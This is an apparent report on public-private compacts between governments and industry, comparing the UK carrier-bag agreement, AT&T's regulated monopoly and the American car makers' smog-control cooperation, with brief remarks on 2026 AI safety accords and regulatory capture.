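# Public-private compacts for steering transformative technology: precedents, design and corporate capture

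## What a public-private compact is

A public-private compact is a negotiated set of commitments in which a government and firms each give something toward a stated social goal. A government might shelve a planned tax while manufacturers cut their emissions, or pay for a vaccine factory whose owner then caps the price of the doses. Compacts are also called covenants, accords, voluntary agreements and responsibility deals. They tend to appear where private companies control a technology that matters a great deal to the public. The newest example is in artificial intelligence, where President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

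A compact sits between pure self-regulation and binding law. Under self-regulation, firms write their own code, decide how to check it and ask nothing of the government. Under binding law, a legislature or regulator sets the rules, and firms must comply or face a penalty whether or not they agreed. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998), a survey for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sorts approaches short of binding law by how far public authorities take part. In unilateral commitments, firms choose both the targets and the rules for meeting them. In public voluntary schemes, an agency writes the standards and firms choose whether to adopt them. In negotiated agreements, firms and public authorities settle the terms together. Negotiated agreements are compacts in the full sense, and a public scheme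 comes close when membership brings a tax break or a delay in enforcement.

A public-private compact may or may not be legally binding. Börkey and Lévêque cite a sample of seven countries in which 90% of Dutch agreements were binding, compared with 2% of German ones. The German share was low because German constitutional law does not allow the government to sign binding agreements. Even a binding Dutch covenant differs from a statute, because each firm had to agree to it. The form closest to law is co-regulation, in which following a negotiated code counts as a way to comply with a binding law.

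### What each side brings

Firms know how the technology works and what a change would cost. They can alter a product without waiting for legislation, and they can choose not to do things the law allows. Börkey and Lévêque found that most European governments preferred agreements for waste management because the technology was still uncertain, and officials needed the industry's help to define a realistic goal. Where public support is large, a compact may also include a benefit-sharing term, under which firms give back part of the gains as money, shares, price limits or supply.

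Governments can offer money, contracts, permits, legal protection or forbearance (holding back a law or penalty they could impose). Conditionality is an obligation attached to such support. Four European deals of the 1990s, all from Börkey and Lévêque's survey, show how much these exchanges can vary.

| Deal | What firms promised | What the government gave | What failure would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
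| Denmark, energy-intensive firms | Every energy saving that an audit found would pay for itself within four years (heavy industry) or six (other firms) | Partial relief from the carbon dioxide tax, and some investment grants | The full tax, plus repayment of the tax already avoided |
| Germany, industry federations | 20% less energy per unit of output by 2005, from a 1990 base | No new ordinances on waste heat and energy audits | New legislation for the whole industry |
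| Netherlands, chemical firms | Emission cuts for 62 substances, through a plan for each company | A say over methods and timetable | A stricter operating licence for the firm concerned |
| Portugal, pulp and paper mills | A dated path back to legal limits they were breaching | Extra time to comply, and financial help | Fines and court cases |

Denmark and the Netherlands also checked firms differently. Danish firms paid the consultants who audited their energy use. This is an external audit, a check by an outside body that the firm may still choose and pay. In the Netherlands, the licensing authorities reviewed each company's plan themselves. This comes closer to independent verification, a check by a body that the firm does not choose or pay and cannot dismiss.

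### Why both sides may prefer a compact to a law

The usual argument for compacts is speed, since the parties can change the terms at their next meeting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Rules can become outdated in the meantime. For example, some rules identify powerful AI models by the amount of computing used in training, but developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by using more computing when it runs.

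The legal scholar Tim Wu made a related case for informality in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that agencies do well to use threats instead of formal rules while an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, but that threats are much harder to justify in a mature industry. If he is right, a compact suits the early years of a technology, and the case for replacing it with law grows as the technology matures.

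Officials also know less than developers. An AI company knows what data it used, what safety problems came up in development and how its models did on internal tests, and it keeps much of this to itself. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator needs facts about a system used only in-house to establish that a law covers it, but has no power to demand those facts until the law applies. A company can solve this problem by volunteering the information. But officials who cannot see inside a company are also poorly placed to judge whether its promise will burden it at all.

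Firms want to know what the government will require of them and, if possible, to influence it. Bryden and colleagues (2013), in *Voluntary agreements between government and business*, reviewed 47 studies of 36 agreements and found that some businesses wanted to avoid a law or prepare for one. Others hoped to show officials which targets were achievable, repair a poor public image or win credit for work already under way. French car makers had a mixture of these motives when they signed an agreement on scrapped vehicles with France's environment ministry. Germany was preparing an ordinance on the subject, and the French firms wanted their own agreement in place first because, Börkey and Lévêque report, they feared the ordinance would set the pattern for European policy.

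Governments often use compacts because they expect them to be cheaper and quicker than legislation, or because they want to be seen acting on a controversial issue without hurting an industry. There is little evidence that compacts are cheaper. Bryden and colleagues could not establish whether voluntary agreements cost more or less than statutes.

### A small example: the supermarket carrier bag

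In 2006 people in the United Kingdom used around 13 billion carrier bags. Retailers had agreed to cut the bags' environmental impact, not their number, by 25% by the end of 2008. In July 2008 a minister, Joan Ruddock, told a UK Parliament committee that the government wanted the power to make shops charge for bags. She said a charge could cut numbers by at least 70%, but retailers would first have a chance to achieve something similar voluntarily. That December seven supermarket chains promised to halve the number of bags from 2006 levels by spring 2009, as the trade site letsrecycle.com reported in *Supermarkets make bold commitment to cut bag use*. The government held back the charge and, according to Marketing Week's *Top supermarkets fall just short on bag reduction* (2009), paid for a consumer campaign.

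The power to impose a charge was the **background threat**, meaning the law, tax, lawsuit or loss of support that firms expect if they refuse or break the compact. The Independent later described the supermarkets' agreements as an effort to forestall the charge. The forbearance was also a loose case of **conditionality**, since it depended on "sufficient progress", a term that Gregory Barker, an opposition member of the committee, pressed Ruddock to define. The supermarkets missed their target by two percentage points, but England had no compulsory charge until 2015. Conditionality was stricter in Denmark, where a firm that broke its promise owed back taxes.

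How much the compact achieved depends on the **baseline**, meaning what would have happened without it. FarmingUK's *Millions fewer carrier bags on England's high streets* gives the official count for England, which fell 48%, from 718 million bags in May 2006 to 372 million in May 2009. But the count had already fallen 26% by 2008, before anyone signed. From that lower level of about 530 million a month, it fell roughly 30% further. Even this may overstate the compact's effect, since Marks & Spencer had begun charging five pence a bag in its food shops that February. Bryden and colleagues warn that an early starting date like this lets firms promise what they are already on the way to doing.

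**Free-riding** means enjoying the credit or protection of a compact while leaving the work to others. Only seven chains signed, yet every other shop in England also escaped the charge. The Welsh environment minister, Jane Davidson, complained that the agreement did not cover all retailers, the environmental news site edie reported. The German energy agreement had a similar weakness, because new legislation would have hit firms that had done their share along with those that had not. It is less clear how often firms free-ride. Börkey and Lévêque expected it to be a serious problem under collective targets, but the little evidence they had did not support this. German industry beat its collective target for phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, partly because substitutes cost no more.

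**Regulatory capture** occurs when an industry acts to steer public policy away from the public interest and toward its own. Ruddock spoke of 70% in July, but the December deal set a target of 50% and left 70% for the longer term. The British Retail Consortium, the supermarkets' trade association, later called the falling numbers "a ringing endorsement" of the voluntary approach. This sort of pattern makes people suspect capture but doesn't prove it, since 50% may have been as much as anyone could manage in six months.

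Bag use then rose again. By 2014 British shoppers were taking 8.5 billion bags a year from the major supermarkets, the fifth annual rise in a row, according to the government's *Plastic bag numbers rise for the fifth year* (2015). In Wales, which had brought in a compulsory charge, use fell by 79% in three years. England followed in October 2015 with a five-pence charge at large shops. In the year to spring 2026 the seven largest retailers in England sold 126 million single-use bags, 98% fewer than in 2014, Asian Trader reports. Part of that fall reflects shoppers switching to sturdier "bags for life", which the count leaves out. Even so, the sequence is hard to read as a success for the voluntary approach, because the quick reduction that accompanied the compact did not last, while the much larger one that accompanied the compulsory charge did.

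### Two questions for every case

Did behaviour change relative to the baseline? And who set the terms?

Meeting a target does not prove that a compact made a difference. The German industry agreement implied that energy efficiency would improve by 1.2% a year between 1987 and 2005, but it had improved by 1.8% a year from 1970 to 1993 without any agreement. Over eighteen years, the agreed rate cuts energy use per unit of output by about 20%, while the earlier rate would have cut it by about 28%. German industry could therefore have met its target while improving more slowly than before. The past trend is only a rough guide to the baseline, because the 1970s brought two oil shocks and the cheapest savings come first. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest a hollow compact, one that changes little or nothing relative to the baseline.

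The second question helps explain such results. In the Netherlands, a democratic process involving parliament set the pollution targets, and industry negotiated only the methods and timing. In Germany, the target was also negotiable. The federal government started with a target of cutting total carbon dioxide emissions by 25 to 30%, but industry eventually pledged to use 20% less energy per unit of output, which would allow total emissions to rise if production grew fast enough. Börkey and Lévêque suggest that the outcomes differed because the threat of regulation was more credible in the Netherlands. A Dutch firm that stayed out would most likely have faced the same targets through regulation, while the German government was anxious not to burden companies further after reunification.

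The two questions can have different answers. The state wrote the standards that Portugal's paper mills were working toward, yet the authorities still needed fines and court cases to make the mills comply. In principle, firms that draft their own terms could draft demanding ones. More often the answers seem to go together. Eastmure (2022) studied England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, a set of pledges by food companies and others that began in 2011, and found that the most powerful retailers and brands had influenced its development and could carry on as usual. In AI, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that the leading laboratories design their own voluntary commitments, define the risks these address and select the criteria for evaluating them.

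This report compares eight cases or groups of cases, from the American telephone network to the AI accords of 2026. Each involves a technology or industry with wide public effects and firms whose cooperation the government needed. Most left a written record of what the parties promised, and the older ones also left evidence of what followed. The cases include clear failures as well as apparent successes.

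Well-documented compacts are not a random sample. By the mid-1990s the European Union alone had more than 300 negotiated environmental agreements, but Bryden and colleagues, searching in English across all countries and sectors, found evaluations of just 36 agreements of any kind. Researchers may be drawn to agreements that did especially well or especially badly, and participants have a motive to exaggerate success because doing so helps them avoid regulation. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which also relied on case studies, judged the environmental effectiveness of such approaches "often questionable". We can learn from well-documented cases how a compact comes to work or fail, but not what share of all compacts succeed.

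## AT&T and the American telephone network, 1913 to 1984

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran the American telephone network with the government's consent. It controlled most of the local telephone companies, nearly all the long-distance lines and the equipment maker Western Electric, which together made up the Bell System. The arrangement was a regulated monopoly, in which the government let AT&T operate largely without rivals while public commissions supervised its prices and expected it to serve everyone. AT&T and the government built up this compact over decades rather than setting it out in a single document. Its main turning points were antitrust settlements in 1913, 1956 and 1982.

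### The Kingsbury Commitment

After Bell's second basic patent lapsed in 1894, roughly 6,000 independent telephone companies started up, and by 1907 they had about half the country's telephones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Hundreds of towns ended up with two unconnected systems, so a business that wanted to reach everyone had to pay for two telephones. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, set out to replace these separate systems with a single network under the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". By universal service he meant that any subscriber could reach any other, not that every home would have a cheap telephone. Vail bought some independents, connected others to Bell's lines as local feeders, and generally refused to connect with companies that competed with Bell in the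 same town.

By the end of 1913, AT&T faced lawsuits over rates or antitrust in almost every state. The Justice Department was suing it over purchases in the Pacific Northwest and regarded a planned takeover in Ohio as a violation of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. Postmaster General Albert Burleson wanted the government to own the long-distance lines. The background threat was unusually strong, since AT&T could lose its acquisitions in court and its long-distance business to the federal government.

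On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wrote to the Attorney General promising that the company would sell its stake of roughly 30% in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. He also promised that AT&T would stop buying competing telephone companies and would open its long-distance lines to independent companies' customers. In return AT&T escaped further federal prosecution for the time being, and calls for public ownership died down. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), the president called it "very gratifying" that AT&T had volunteered. The businessman George Perkins, who wanted a federal commission to regulate large companies, objected to settling such matters case by case through private negotiation. In The American's *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913), he predicted that the Bell System would end up controlling the connected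 calls.

AT&T sold its stake in Western Union, as it had promised. The sale did little harm to its main business, because Western Union had never been a serious rival in long-distance telephony.

The promise on long-distance connections changed almost nothing. It applied only to exchanges (the local offices that switch calls) more than fifty miles apart, and 95% of calls at the time covered less than that. An independent company had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange. Its customers then paid Bell's normal toll plus a ten-cent surcharge, two to three times what state commissions usually set. Bell handled the rest of the call with its own wires and operators, which shut independent long-distance companies out of the business. Bell's customers could not call the independent's customers in return. There is no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted these terms. By the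 start of 1914, two-thirds of independent telephones already had a Bell connection under earlier private contracts, and the number of connected telephones grew more slowly after the letter than before it.

The ban on acquisitions had more effect, and seems to have prolonged by about three years a slowdown that had already begun. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* reports that AT&T bought about 136,000 telephones from other companies in 1912, only 19,000 in 1913, and then between 23,000 and 34,000 a year until 1916. Kingsbury wrote his letter in the last two weeks of 1913, so the big drop came before it. AT&T was already holding back while it feared prosecution, and had postponed or abandoned 29 purchases in Nebraska, Iowa and Minnesota because of a letter Vail wrote in August 1912.

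The Northwest case shows that the government could have obtained stricter terms. That suit ended in March 1914 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. In *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon found that the defendants had tried to monopolize telephone service between Oregon, Washington and Idaho. He ordered Bell's Pacific company to sell its shares in a competing long-distance company within 90 days, to a buyer he would approve. Bell also had to connect named rivals in both directions, at rates close to those its own customers paid. In Seattle, Tacoma and Bellingham, callers could choose their long-distance company, and the rivals could station an employee to listen while Bell's operator took the request. This gave the rivals independent verification, since Bell neither chose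 nor paid the listener. The Kingsbury letter provided for no such verification. The head of Buffalo's independent company complained to the Justice Department about AT&T's terms for connection, without success.

### From a pause to a monopoly

The ban on acquisitions gave way largely because the public wanted one telephone system. In 1915 Los Angeles voters backed compulsory connection between the city's two networks by 63,194 to 14,921. A city engineer had already calculated that a switching centre to join them would cost about $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, or roughly a third of both companies' revenue. The city pressed for a merger instead, and a Bell-owned company took over in May 1917. Bell got Buffalo in a trade that gave the independents Rochester and Jamestown, which left each city with one network. Some customers paid more as a result, including a Buffalo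 telegraph company that expected its telephone bill to triple.

Federal officials relaxed the ban to allow such deals. In 1914 the Attorney General said that competing local exchanges could merge even if Bell was one of the owners. In 1917 the Justice Department let AT&T buy a competitor if it sold as many telephones to independents elsewhere. The government took over the whole industry for a year from August 1918 and continued to consolidate it. In 1921 Congress ended the ban with the Willis-Graham Act, which let telephone companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal regulator. By 1934 the commission had approved 271 of 274 acquisitions. According to Broadband Breakfast, Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939.

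Regulatory capture explains only part of this history. AT&T wanted a monopoly and wrote the terms of 1913 to protect its position, but many independents wanted to sell, and city councils, voters and state regulators often supported the mergers. Officials had the antitrust powers to block the mergers and chose not to. They had promised the public both competition and a unified network, and they mostly chose the network when the two conflicted.

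In return for its monopoly, AT&T accepted regulation of local service by state commissions and, from 1934, of interstate service by the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Universal service, which had meant a connected network, came to mean an affordable one. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, AT&T charged more than cost for long-distance calls, city service and business lines, and used the surplus to keep prices low for local calls, rural areas and homes. This cross-subsidy, as economists call it, works only if the customers who pay too much have no alternative, because a rival free to pick its customers would offer them a lower price and leave AT&T with those who are expensive to serve. AT&T could therefore use the benefit to households as an argument for keeping competitors out.

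### The 1956 decree and how AT&T won it

Regulators had particular trouble judging Western Electric's prices. Bell's local companies bought their equipment from this sister firm and recovered the cost through telephone rates, so the public would pay for any overcharging. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, the department asked the court to make AT&T sell Western Electric, to split the manufacturer into three companies, and to require AT&T to seek competitive bids and license its patents.

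The election of Dwight Eisenhower in 1952 brought in an administration friendlier to business. Stanley Barnes, the new head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, inherited 144 cases and wanted to quickly settle as many as he could. AT&T and Justice Department staff met privately in April and July 1953. The government staff suggested that the department might let AT&T keep Western Electric, but needed a concession in return to avoid looking soft on monopolies.

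AT&T was meanwhile building missiles and managing Sandia, a national weapons laboratory, and would soon win a major contract for SAGE, a computerized air-defence system. It persuaded Defense Department officials that breaking up Western Electric would disrupt such work, and they lobbied Barnes to dismiss the case. They may well have been right about the disruption. But the department was relying on AT&T both for weapons and for advice on whether AT&T should be broken up. The same conflict of interest could arise where governments depend on a few AI developers.

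In late 1955 the Justice Department also asked the FCC for its view. Bernard Strassburg, a lawyer on the commission's staff, drafted a reply that described its powers over telephone rates. He also acknowledged that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them, and that the commission's powers were only as effective as the resources it had to use them. The commissioners removed both admissions before sending the letter. The commission also told the Justice Department that it saw no need for AT&T to sell Western Electric.

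The two sides announced their settlement on 24 January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, but the decree limited AT&T to regulated communications services and Western Electric to making equipment for the Bell System and the government. These limits kept AT&T out of the computer business, which its managers did not then see as much of a loss. AT&T also had to license its patents to any applicant, royalty-free for existing patents and at a reasonable royalty for later ones.

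Critics attacked the settlement as far too easy on AT&T, and Congress investigated. The AT&T volume of the House Antitrust Subcommittee's *Consent decree program of the Department of Justice* (1958) covers seventeen days of hearings between March and May 1958. The subcommittee issued its *Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1959) the following January. The Federal Judicial Center notes that the hearings damaged the Antitrust Division's reputation. The negotiations fit the definition of regulatory capture better than the mergers of the 1910s do, because AT&T worked through one part of the government to weaken a case that another part had brought. It is harder to say how much the lobbying changed the result, because Barnes wanted to clear his docket anyway and his staff had raised the idea of a settlement early on.

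### What free patents did for innovation

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured how the patent licences affected follow-on innovation. The study compared each Bell patent with closely matching patents that belonged to other companies and that the decree did not touch. It counted the later patents that cited each group, over the next five years according to AcaWiki's summary of the research. A general rise in inventive activity in a field after 1956 would have increased citations to both groups, so an extra increase for Bell's patents suggests that the decree caused it.

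In a 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that follow-on innovation rose 17%, with young and small companies accounting for most of the increase. In the 2020 article, they report that the free patents led to a lasting rise in innovation in other industries but made no measurable difference in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about.

The likely reason is that a firm with a patent licence still needed customers. A small firm could use Bell's inventions to make a new electronic product and sell it to anyone, but the main buyers for a better telephone switch were Bell companies, which bought from Western Electric. In other industries, the decree opened the patents and also kept AT&T out of the market, and AT&T's absence may also have encouraged new firms.

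AT&T already licensed its technology fairly freely before 1956, and had spread knowledge of the transistor, the electronic switch its laboratory invented. History of Computer Communications therefore doubts that the decree changed AT&T's behavior. But the comparison with matched patents suggests that the decree did matter, at least to smaller firms. Patent citations are an imperfect measure because they count patented inventions, not products that people used. Even so, this is much better evidence than exists for most compacts, and it shows that the settlement had a benefit even though it failed at its original purpose.

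### Cheap service and excluded rivals

Defenders of the regulated monopoly could point to cheap and nearly universal telephone service, high technical quality and Bell Laboratories, which AT&T founded in the 1920s and built into the leading corporate laboratory of its day. A secure income from telephone customers made it easier to pay for research with no immediate use. Some evidence also suggested that Western Electric did not overcharge. In the 1940s, a California regulator found that the company's prices were 45% below the average of independent manufacturers.

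The country may not have needed a monopoly to spread the telephone. The number of telephones per person grew by an average of 23.7% a year between 1894 and 1907, when Bell and the independents were competing, compared with 9.7% in the decade before. These figures show that competition could bring telephones to towns and farms that Bell had neglected. They do not prove that it would have done better over the following seventy years, because growth is easier from a small base. Competition had failed to connect the networks to each other, and regulators could have tried harder to require this.

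AT&T also used its control of the network to keep out harmless products. Its rules forbade customers to attach anything to a telephone that the company had not supplied. It applied them to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private, and to a plastic cover on a telephone book. AT&T argued that the cup distorted speech and so harmed the person at the other end. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court overruled the commission in November 1956, eight years after the manufacturer had complained. Companies that sold answering machines had a similar fight. AT&T said it could guarantee good service only if it controlled everything attached to its lines, and some devices might have caused faults. But AT&T was judging the safety of products that competed with its own, and for years the regulator accepted its judgment.

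### Why the bargain ended

AT&T began to face competition in both telephone equipment and long-distance service in the late 1960s, as the Federal Judicial Center describes. In 1968 the FCC allowed customers to connect telephones that other companies had made. AT&T then required a protective device between those telephones and its lines. It supplied the devices itself, and competitors alleged that it did so slowly. In 1969 the FCC let a small company called MCI offer private lines between offices in St. Louis and Chicago. MCI later began offering ordinary long-distance calls, and in 1977 an appeals court ruled that the FCC had to let it compete.

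These calls still began and ended on AT&T's local lines. Bell's local companies could charge MCI more for access than they charged AT&T's own long-distance division, much as the Kingsbury letter had let Bell set a high price for connections in 1913. The cross-subsidies made the conflict worse. Long-distance rates were above cost, which attracted competitors, and AT&T could not match their prices without giving up money that kept local service cheap. The FCC admitted in the early 1970s that it could not effectively regulate Western Electric's prices.

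In November 1974 the Justice Department sued again, this time to separate AT&T from both Western Electric and the local companies. It argued that the 1956 decree had failed to prevent unreasonable restraints on competition. The Defense Department once more took AT&T's side, and AT&T's lawyers submitted as evidence a paper in which the department said that a break-up would endanger national security. A task force from several departments advised President Ronald Reagan to drop the case, but William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, refused. He feared that AT&T would use steady profits from its regulated local monopoly to undercut rivals in other markets. He thought the only lasting remedy was to put the local monopoly and the competitive businesses under different owners.

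AT&T had its own reasons to settle. In September 1981 Judge Harold Greene, who was hearing the case, wrote that the government's evidence showed the Bell System had broken antitrust law in several ways over a long period. The company also wanted to sell computers, which the 1956 decree forbade. Under a settlement announced in January 1982, AT&T gave up its local companies, the least profitable part of the business, and kept Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and the long-distance network. In exchange, it could enter the computer market.

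The Tunney Act, passed after the 1956 settlement, required a judge to decide whether such a deal was in the public interest. Greene received over six hundred comments, as he noted in *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982). He held a public hearing and changed several terms, one of which barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for seven years. The local companies became seven independent regional firms on 1 January 1984. Local telephone rates then rose, which suggests that the old subsidies had been real, and customers reported worse service. In 2005 one of the seven bought what was left of AT&T and took its name.

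## Car makers and cleaner engines, 1953 to 2009

The telephone industry had one dominant company, but the car industry had several. Officials hoped the car makers would share their knowledge and still compete to be first with cleaner engines. American car makers agreed to share their smog-control patents in 1955 and joined a federal research programme in 1993. European car makers promised in 1998 to cut carbon dioxide emissions from new cars.

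### Why sharing patents slowed the work

Los Angeles had its first severe smog in 1943. By 1952 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, had shown that it forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons (here, mostly unburned fuel), both of which cars emitted in large amounts. In February 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a member of the county's governing board, began writing to the heads of car companies to ask what they would do about the smog. A General Motors official replied that no other community had this complaint, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a chronology of early emissions law. That December the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members made nearly all American cars, set up a committee on the problem. The committee visited Los Angeles the next month, and its engineers left convinced that the smog was serious.

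The car makers decided to work on pollution control together. Under a cross-licensing agreement of July 1955, the association's members and a few suppliers had to share certain pollution-control technology royalty-free with each other. TIME later reported that the federal government had encouraged car makers to cooperate. This was a loose compact, in which the industry promised a joint solution and officials waited for one. Officials had few other options at first. The county's lawyer had advised Hahn in 1953 that the county could not require a control device until a satisfactory one was on the market. The companies best placed to invent such a device could therefore influence when regulation began.

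James Zeder, a Chrysler vice president, defended the arrangement in April 1955. He said that competition usually gave the best results, but that where the public interest was at stake, companies could solve a problem faster by sharing knowledge and dividing the work. His speech is among the evidence in a confidential memorandum, apparently by Justice Department lawyers, that Representative Phillip Burton placed in the Congressional Record (1971). Some of the joint work supported Zeder's argument. The association's engineers surveyed Los Angeles traffic and designed a standard driving test, which California used as the model for its first exhaust standards in 1959.

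Smog controls raised the price of a car and gave the buyer almost nothing in return, since one car's exhaust makes no noticeable difference to the air its owner breathes. Lloyd Withrow, who headed General Motors' fuels and lubricants department, wrote that the company could not justify developing exhaust controls on business grounds. It could hope for a return only if a law required them.

That hope might have been enough to make one company go first. If California required a device that one company had patented, its rivals would have to pay a royalty on every car they sold there, but the 1955 agreement set that royalty at zero. A company might also have wanted public credit for being first. In January 1958, after Ford had publicized its work on a catalyst, the association's engineering committee called for a single announcement and a single adoption date for any device, so that no company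 would gain "competitive publicity advantages". A company that moved first would now pay for its research and share the rewards with everyone, and holding back was safe as long as the others did the same.

Free patents had a better effect in AT&T's 1956 settlement, which opened the company's existing inventions to small firms that could build new products with them. The car makers instead promised to share future inventions with rivals they would otherwise have tried to beat.

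### Two delays

The first control the industry adopted was the cheapest, positive crankcase ventilation. Some of the fuel mixture in an engine leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, and most cars of the 1950s vented it into the air. The ventilation system feeds it back into the engine to burn. Some taxis and military vehicles already had the system, which would add about $10 to the price of a car. In November 1959 the association announced that its members would fit it to all new cars in California by January 1961. Wallace Berry, the research director of American Motors, wrote in an internal memorandum that the timing might slow regulation and deter the governor from calling a special session of the legislature. The governor called one anyway, and in April 1960 he signed a law that created a state board to certify pollution controls.

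In August 1961 Abraham Ribicoff, the federal health secretary, warned that he would ask for a national law unless the companies agreed by January to fit the crankcase system nationwide by the 1964 model year. Under this threat, they agreed in December to do so a year earlier, in the 1963 model year. But Ford abandoned the promise during the 1964 model year, when it went back to venting crankcase gases into the air on most of its cars, except those bound for states that by then required the control by law.

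Exhaust controls were harder to develop, so not all of the slow progress was strategic. One early device cut hydrocarbons by less than 25%, and Ford dropped its catalyst because it did not reduce carbon monoxide. But in March 1962 Chrysler's engineers found that a fairly inexpensive set of engine changes, the Cleaner Air Package, could meet California's standards, although the cars would need more frequent tuning. In November Chrysler announced that it would test the package on production cars, and other members of the association privately accused it of breaking the policy of uniform adoption.

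California's 1960 law required exhaust controls only after the state board had approved at least two devices, and then allowed a year to comply. This gave the car makers a shared reason to keep devices away from the board. In January 1964, expecting two approvals soon, the association's engineering committee set a goal of delaying compliance until the 1967 model year. In March the committee's secretary, William Sherman, proposed that if the board approved two devices, the companies should claim they lacked the engineering time to fit them to 1966 models. He also advised avoiding the subject for a month or two, because the problem had "some tendency to 'go away'".

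In June the board approved four devices, all from companies outside the car industry. The law now applied to 1966 models. Within two months the four largest car makers announced that most of their 1966 cars for California would have exhaust controls after all.

The outside inventors could break the deadlock because they had not joined the car makers' policy of waiting for each other. They gained little, because the car makers fitted new cars with their own systems and never with any of the four approved devices. According to the memorandum in the Congressional Record, such refusals discouraged independent companies that had spent millions of dollars on research. California's approach may therefore have been hard to repeat, since an inventor who had seen all four devices turned down would have had little reason to pay for developing another.

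### The 1969 lawsuit and its settlement

In January 1965 Los Angeles County asked the U.S. Attorney General to investigate the car makers for conspiracy. A grand jury gathered evidence for eighteen months but issued no indictment. The leaked memorandum recommended criminal charges against the association and the four largest companies. Instead, on 10 January 1969, the Justice Department filed a civil suit accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents from outsiders. The department alleged that they had agreed to delay the nationwide introduction of the crankcase system by a year, had claimed that exhaust controls on 1966 models were "technologically impossible", and had used the cross-licensing agreement to hold down what they paid outside inventors. The companies denied any wrongdoing, and Chrysler argued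 that the charges would discourage the kind of joint work the government wanted.

No trial tested these claims, and the memorandum gives only the prosecutors' side. But its most damaging evidence comes from the industry's own papers, including minutes from April 1955 that record a committee's view that no company should "obtain competitive advantage" from solving the problem. The companies allegedly delayed crankcase controls by only one year, and they tried and failed to delay exhaust controls by another. A larger loss may be the progress that fourteen years of real competition would have produced, which nobody can measure.

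The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. The consent decree, reproduced in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), barred the companies from agreeing to delay installing pollution controls or to restrict publicity about their research. They could no longer exchange confidential research on the controls, promise each other future patents or jointly assess the value of an outsider's patent. The decree also barred them from making joint statements to a regulator about whether they could meet a standard, unless the regulator had authorized it in writing. They had to leave the 1955 agreement and license the existing patents under it royalty-free to anyone. The Justice Department could inspect their records.

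The decree still allowed companies to share basic research on how emissions cause smog and methods for measuring emissions. It separated knowledge that helps everyone from decisions that each company should make alone. That distinction would also matter in drafting the antitrust exemptions some people propose for AI safety cooperation.

Many states and cities objected to the settlement. They wanted a trial or an admission of liability because, unlike a consent decree, either could have given them ready-made evidence in suits for triple damages under antitrust law. Judge Jesse Curtis turned them down and noted that the companies would never have settled on those terms (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). Fifteen states then asked the Supreme Court to order the companies to speed up their research. A federal appeals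 court later dismissed antitrust suits by 22 states and other plaintiffs (*In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1976).

The bans on sharing confidential research and on joint statements would lapse after ten years unless the department asked the court to extend them. In August 1981 the department and the companies agreed to let them lapse, but the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, challenged the agreement. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), Curtis set the agreement aside that November because the department had ignored the public procedures of the Tunney Act, which also opened AT&T's 1982 settlement to public comment. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then allowed lawful joint research,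 kept the ban on agreeing to delay, and expired after five years.

### A research partnership with a distant goal

From 1993 the US federal government helped fund joint research by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler (part of DaimlerChrysler from 1998) through the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. The partners aimed to develop an affordable family car that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of gasoline, up to three times the fuel economy of cars at the time, without giving up size, comfort, range or speed.

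This cooperation had a more limited purpose than the smog agreement. The companies faced foreign competition and wanted to avoid each paying for the same early research. The cooperation also had better outside scrutiny. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the programme every year and published its findings. The committee could identify obstacles and give advice, but it could not make a company build anything.

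By August 2001 the government had spent $814 million, or roughly $100 million a year. The National Research Council concluded in its seventh review that the car makers were unlikely to produce an affordable 80-mpg car by 2004, according to DieselNet's *NRC issues 7th independent review of the PNGV program* (2001). In the council's *Review of the Research Program of the Partnership for a New Generation* (2001), the committee also commented on the goals for the first time, because the car market and American emission standards had changed so much since 1993.

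Defenders could point to the council's previous review, which, according to the technology-policy group SSTI, had called the programme "an unqualified success". The two verdicts are compatible because the committee assessed work on components, advanced materials and emissions as well as progress toward a complete car, and good research can yield useful parts even if nobody can yet build an affordable car from them. That is a respectable result for a research programme, but it does less for the social goal, because a better component saves fuel only once it is in a car on the road.

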